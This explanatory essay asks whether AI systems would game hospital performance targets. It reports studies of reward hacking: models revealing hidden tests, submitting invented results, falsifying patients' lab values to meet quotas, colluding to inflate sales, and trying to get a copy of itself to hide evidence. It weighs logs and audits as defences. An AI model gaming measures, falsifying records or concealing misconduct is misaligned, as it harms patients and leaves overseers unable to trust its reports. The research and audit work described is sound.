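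With active gaming, however, a wider search can leave patients worse off, because the hospital can end up with a program that does almost nothing for them. Suppose one version in 100 prevents no returns but steers staff towards observation for five returning patients in every 100 whom they would otherwise have readmitted. Its measured effect is about five, so it would usually beat 99 versions that don't game the measure. A hospital that tests ten versions has about a 10% chance of including one like this. With 100 versions the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is almost certain.

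Testing the winner again on new patients would help distinguish the two problems. The measured effect of a winner that did not relabel would fall from 3.5 to about 1.8, because its luck would not repeat, while the relabelling version would score about five again.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove more generally that the effect of over-optimizing a measure depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the true goal. If such gaps are common enough, pushing harder on the measure can be harmful rather than just useless. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) notes that Manheim and Garrabrant also distinguish selection from adversarial behaviour.

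The calculation shows that a system under pressure can find a loophole, but not that it usually will. English emergency departments responded to the four-hour limit with unnecessary admissions, but also with faster care. Results from the simulated hospital were also mixed. Wang and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite the hospital's rules and kept the versions that scored best. When the score was profit alone, exaggerated coding increased. When the score combined funds with reputation and penalised unsafe care, exaggerated coding disappeared, refusals of patients halved, and the hospital kept most of the money.

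The second premise is therefore true of many measures, but the share of a measured improvement that comes from gaming depends on whether gaming is easier than improving care.

### Reward hacking in current AI systems

AI might make gaming easier. Many AI systems already engage in reward hacking, scoring well on a training or test measure in a way their designers did not intend.

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, could not get a reliable result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR's test, as described in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated the attempts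 in which the model cheated.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests it would later face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Counting every pass as a success would put the model's ability more than 20 times higher than METR's usual method does. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and it believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

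Training may be part of the cause. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two DeepSeek models that share the same base. The one trained mainly on examples exploited a loophole in 0.6% of tests, compared with 13.9% for the one trained mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for successful results. In one task, this second model found that the checking program did not open the required output file, so it submitted an empty file with invented results.

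The DeepSeek models differed in all of their later training, not just in reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning is a likely but unproven cause. The 13 models in Thaman's study are also no longer the newest. All of them exploited loopholes more often when the honest solution was harder, and a hospital with too few appointments to meet its target is in a similar position.

*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a medical example. It describes training models to diagnose patients by rewarding diagnoses that matched the correct answer. The models learned to add rare diseases to every case. The program that marked the answers also favoured vague diagnoses, because these matched many diseases. The researchers added a penalty for such answers. A coding tool rewarded for each extra diagnosis might learn to do something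 similar.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of hospital-like tasks. It tested 12 models on 40 invented jobs, 19 of them in health care or drug research. In each job, a performance goal conflicted with a legal, ethical or safety rule, and the model could often change the files used to determine its score. Four AI judges decided whether the model had intentionally broken the rules. The rate of intentional violations they found ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

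| Type of task | Share of runs with a violation, all models |
|---|---|
| Health-care management, including patient satisfaction scores | 62.5% |
| Patient safety monitoring | 37.5% |
| Appointments | 25.0% |
| Billing | 16.7% |
| Reporting surgical accidents | 13.6% |

One task was to invite 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. The model MiniMax-M2.7 rewrote the other 25 patients' laboratory results, suggesting without evidence that the original values were data entry errors. In another task, a patient had severe abdominal pain and fever, and the hospital wanted tests to cost no more than $500. The smaller of two Qwen models left out a scan to stay within the limit. The larger one ordered the scan and accepted a bad cost score.

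AI can also make gaming easier for people. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) describes a course in which students used AI agents to write software and had a target of 100,000 lines of code. Some students had the agents produce filler. Without the filler, only one project still reached the target, and the projects' combined length fell from 781,000 lines to about 380,000. The motive came from the students, just as it might come from a doctor who has a billing bonus and uses an honest AI scribe.

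### Evidence that AI need not game

These rates don't predict how often AI would misbehave in hospitals. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling rates from different tests, because the rates depend on the task and the software around the model. It also warns against using them to infer that larger models cheat more. Li and colleagues deliberately built loopholes into some of their tasks, and no human checked the AI judges' decisions.

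Differences between models also weaken the third premise. In a word-game test described in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), two of five models never used the hidden solution. The other three often took several games to find it, but then almost always used it again.

Simple precautions can greatly reduce gaming. Thaman protected the files used for marking, checked each step and made other changes to the test environment. The rate of exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the models completed almost as many tasks as before.

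*CoffeeBench* (2026), by researchers at Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, shows how much instructions can matter. AI agents ran competing coffee companies in a simulation. The researchers saw no misconduct when they set no target. They then told the agents running two coffee roasters to reach $20,000 in revenue or be replaced. In all three runs where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled both roasters, the companies sold each other the same amount of coffee at about 60 times the market price, so each could record $30,000 in sales.

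When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second company, it refused the deal despite having the same target. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either warning of an audit or banning fraud, also ended the inflated trades.

A narrower fix did not work as well. When the target was profit instead of revenue, the researchers changed the accounting rules to write down overpriced stock. Inflated trades became rare, but the two Astra agents began influencing the market price used for the valuation. A hospital that closes one loophole could face the same problem.

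The third premise is therefore plausible but not true of AI in general. In the same tests, some current systems readily find and use loopholes, especially under pressure, while others almost never do.

### How far these tests resemble a hospital

Coding tests are unusually easy to cheat on. The model can try repeatedly, often gets quick feedback, and may be able to read or change the program that marks its work. Medicare's readmission penalties depend on discharges from years earlier, so software advising a doctor on a ward could not quickly learn how its advice affected the penalty. A doctor also usually decides whether to act on the advice, and the software cannot edit a patient's condition as it might edit a marking program.

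But much hospital gaming has involved records. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), schedulers shortened recorded waits by changing one field in a booking program. Software could also change or suggest waiting-list entries, diagnosis codes and orders for observation. An agent that can edit appointments and is told to keep every wait under 14 days would be in much the same position as the models in these tests.

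The prediction is therefore much stronger for scheduling, coding and list-checking software than for software that advises on treatment. It is stronger still where a manager tells the software that the target must be met.

An AI system could have learned to favour a measure that it never sees while it works. If a developer repeatedly keeps the version that brings in the most revenue, that version may exaggerate diagnoses even though nobody asked it to. The developer would catch this only by testing the system's notes for accuracy as well as revenue.

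### Staff who refuse and software that keeps logs

A scheduler or a nurse can refuse to enter a false time, warn a colleague or tell an inspector. They may also know something that is not in the record, for example that a patient on a list still needs surgery. If software takes over the work, fewer people may be able to notice when a record is wrong.

But these human checks were weak at the VA's Phoenix hospital and at Stafford, where staff falsified times under pressure to meet a target.

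AI systems can refuse too, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. Others behave more like the schedulers who knew the dates were false. When Li and colleagues later showed the models records of their own conduct, seven of the 11 that had broken rules judged at least 82% of their violations unethical.

A hospital that dislikes a system's refusals can change the system's instructions or buy a different product, which is easier than replacing a whole department. The same software may also run in hundreds of hospitals, so one bad setting could affect many more of them than one dishonest supervisor could, though a correction could spread just as quickly.

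Logs are the strongest reason to doubt the fourth premise. Phoenix staff destroyed the printed pages that showed when veterans had first called. Software that answered those calls could have stored the time of every request. In *Is This Code Mine?*, the complete record of the students' work revealed every case of filler, including some that the agents had openly described as filler. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes web-browsing agents whose test scores seemed to reflect research skill, but whose logs showed that they had found the answers online and copied them.

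A log may not explain why a system did something. Thaman found no stated reason in 28% of exploits. Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Catching Agents*, told AI agents about a marking scheme that gave full marks for a wrong answer to a clinical question. Of the agents that switched to the rewarded answer, only one in ten mentioned the scheme when the question was in text, and one in 134 when it involved an X-ray. The experiment had no valid comparison group, so some agents may have switched for other reasons. An auditor can still see a changed date or diagnosis in a log without knowing why it was changed.

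Concealment would be a bigger problem. According to METR, OpenAI reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR is somewhat reassured that people caught this, but says it could worry more if later models appeared to behave much better, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

Replacing staff with software could therefore strengthen the checks on gaming, if the hospital keeps full logs where the software cannot alter them and someone outside the hospital reads them. Many hospitals may not meet those conditions. The network in the Abridge study kept recordings for only 30 days, and the VA ignored evidence it already had.

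### Whether AI can make auditing cheap

AI could help auditors check more records by doing much of the reading. If one record in 100 is false, an auditor who checks 50 will probably find nothing wrong. Checking 500 gives a more than 99% chance of finding at least one false record, but few auditors could check that many at every hospital themselves.

The software could be useful without being perfect. Suppose it examines 1,000 records, ten of them false, and flags all ten along with 10% of the genuine ones. A person would then have to check 109 records instead of 1,000.

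The software's method of checking matters more than how much it reads. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues had two AI agents give the same wrong answer to a question from a medical licensing exam, and a third agent adopted it in 38% of cases. They then tested ways to detect copied answers. An AI judge that read only the discussion caught 93% of copied answers on these exam questions and raised no false alarms, but on one set of X-rays it wrongly flagged 94% of the answers that had not been copied.

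A second checker asked the agent the same question again without showing it the discussion. On those X-rays, this checker had a false alarm rate of 13%, though it missed about a fifth of the copied answers. The experiments used older Google models and did not involve hospital audits, but they support the familiar lesson that an auditor learns more by phoning the patient or finding the original request than by rereading the hospital's account.

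Cheap audits could also shift gaming from coding to patient selection. When Wang and colleagues increased audits of coding in their simulated hospital, exaggerated coding fell, but teams' preference for simple patients more than doubled. The simulated teams followed fixed rules that already included ways to turn away difficult cases, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real hospitals. Auditors would still benefit from monitoring which patients get treated as well as how staff code them.

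### Whether higher scores would still help patients

Even if all four premises hold, patients could be better off with AI than without it. The four-hour target probably saved lives despite the gaming it caused. If software helped hospitals meet such a target, patients with sepsis or strokes might get treatment sooner, even if the hospitals' scores exaggerated the benefit.

This reply is strong for waiting times but much weaker for recorded diagnoses or removals from a waiting list, where a hospital can improve the number without treating anyone.

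The table shows how each kind of gaming would probably look with AI. Most of the signs can also appear without AI, so a fair test would compare hospitals that use the software with similar ones that do not.

| Kind of gaming | Likely form with AI | Sign that would reveal it | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunching | Software moves patients close to the time limit ahead of sicker ones | More patients leave just before the limit, while sicker patients wait longer | Waits fall at every length, including for the sickest |
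| Falsification | A scheduling agent enters the first free appointment as the date the patient wanted | Call logs show that the patient asked for an earlier date | Independent checks find fewer false dates than when staff make the bookings |
| Neglect of the unmeasured | Software gives follow-up slots to new patients because only their waits count | Overdue follow-ups rise as waits for new patients fall | Both improve more than at similar hospitals |
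| Removal from the count | List-checking software recommends removing patients who do not answer a message | More of the removed patients return with a new referral, or still need care when an auditor calls | They need further care no more often than patients removed by staff without the software |
| Reclassification | Software that predicts readmission prompts doctors to choose observation | Readmissions fall and observation stays rise, but total days back in hospital do not change | Total days back in hospital fall for similar patients |
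| Exaggerated severity coding | A scribe or coding tool adds diagnoses that raise payments or the expected death rate | Recorded illness rises without matching test results or treatment | Recordings and test results confirm the added diagnoses |
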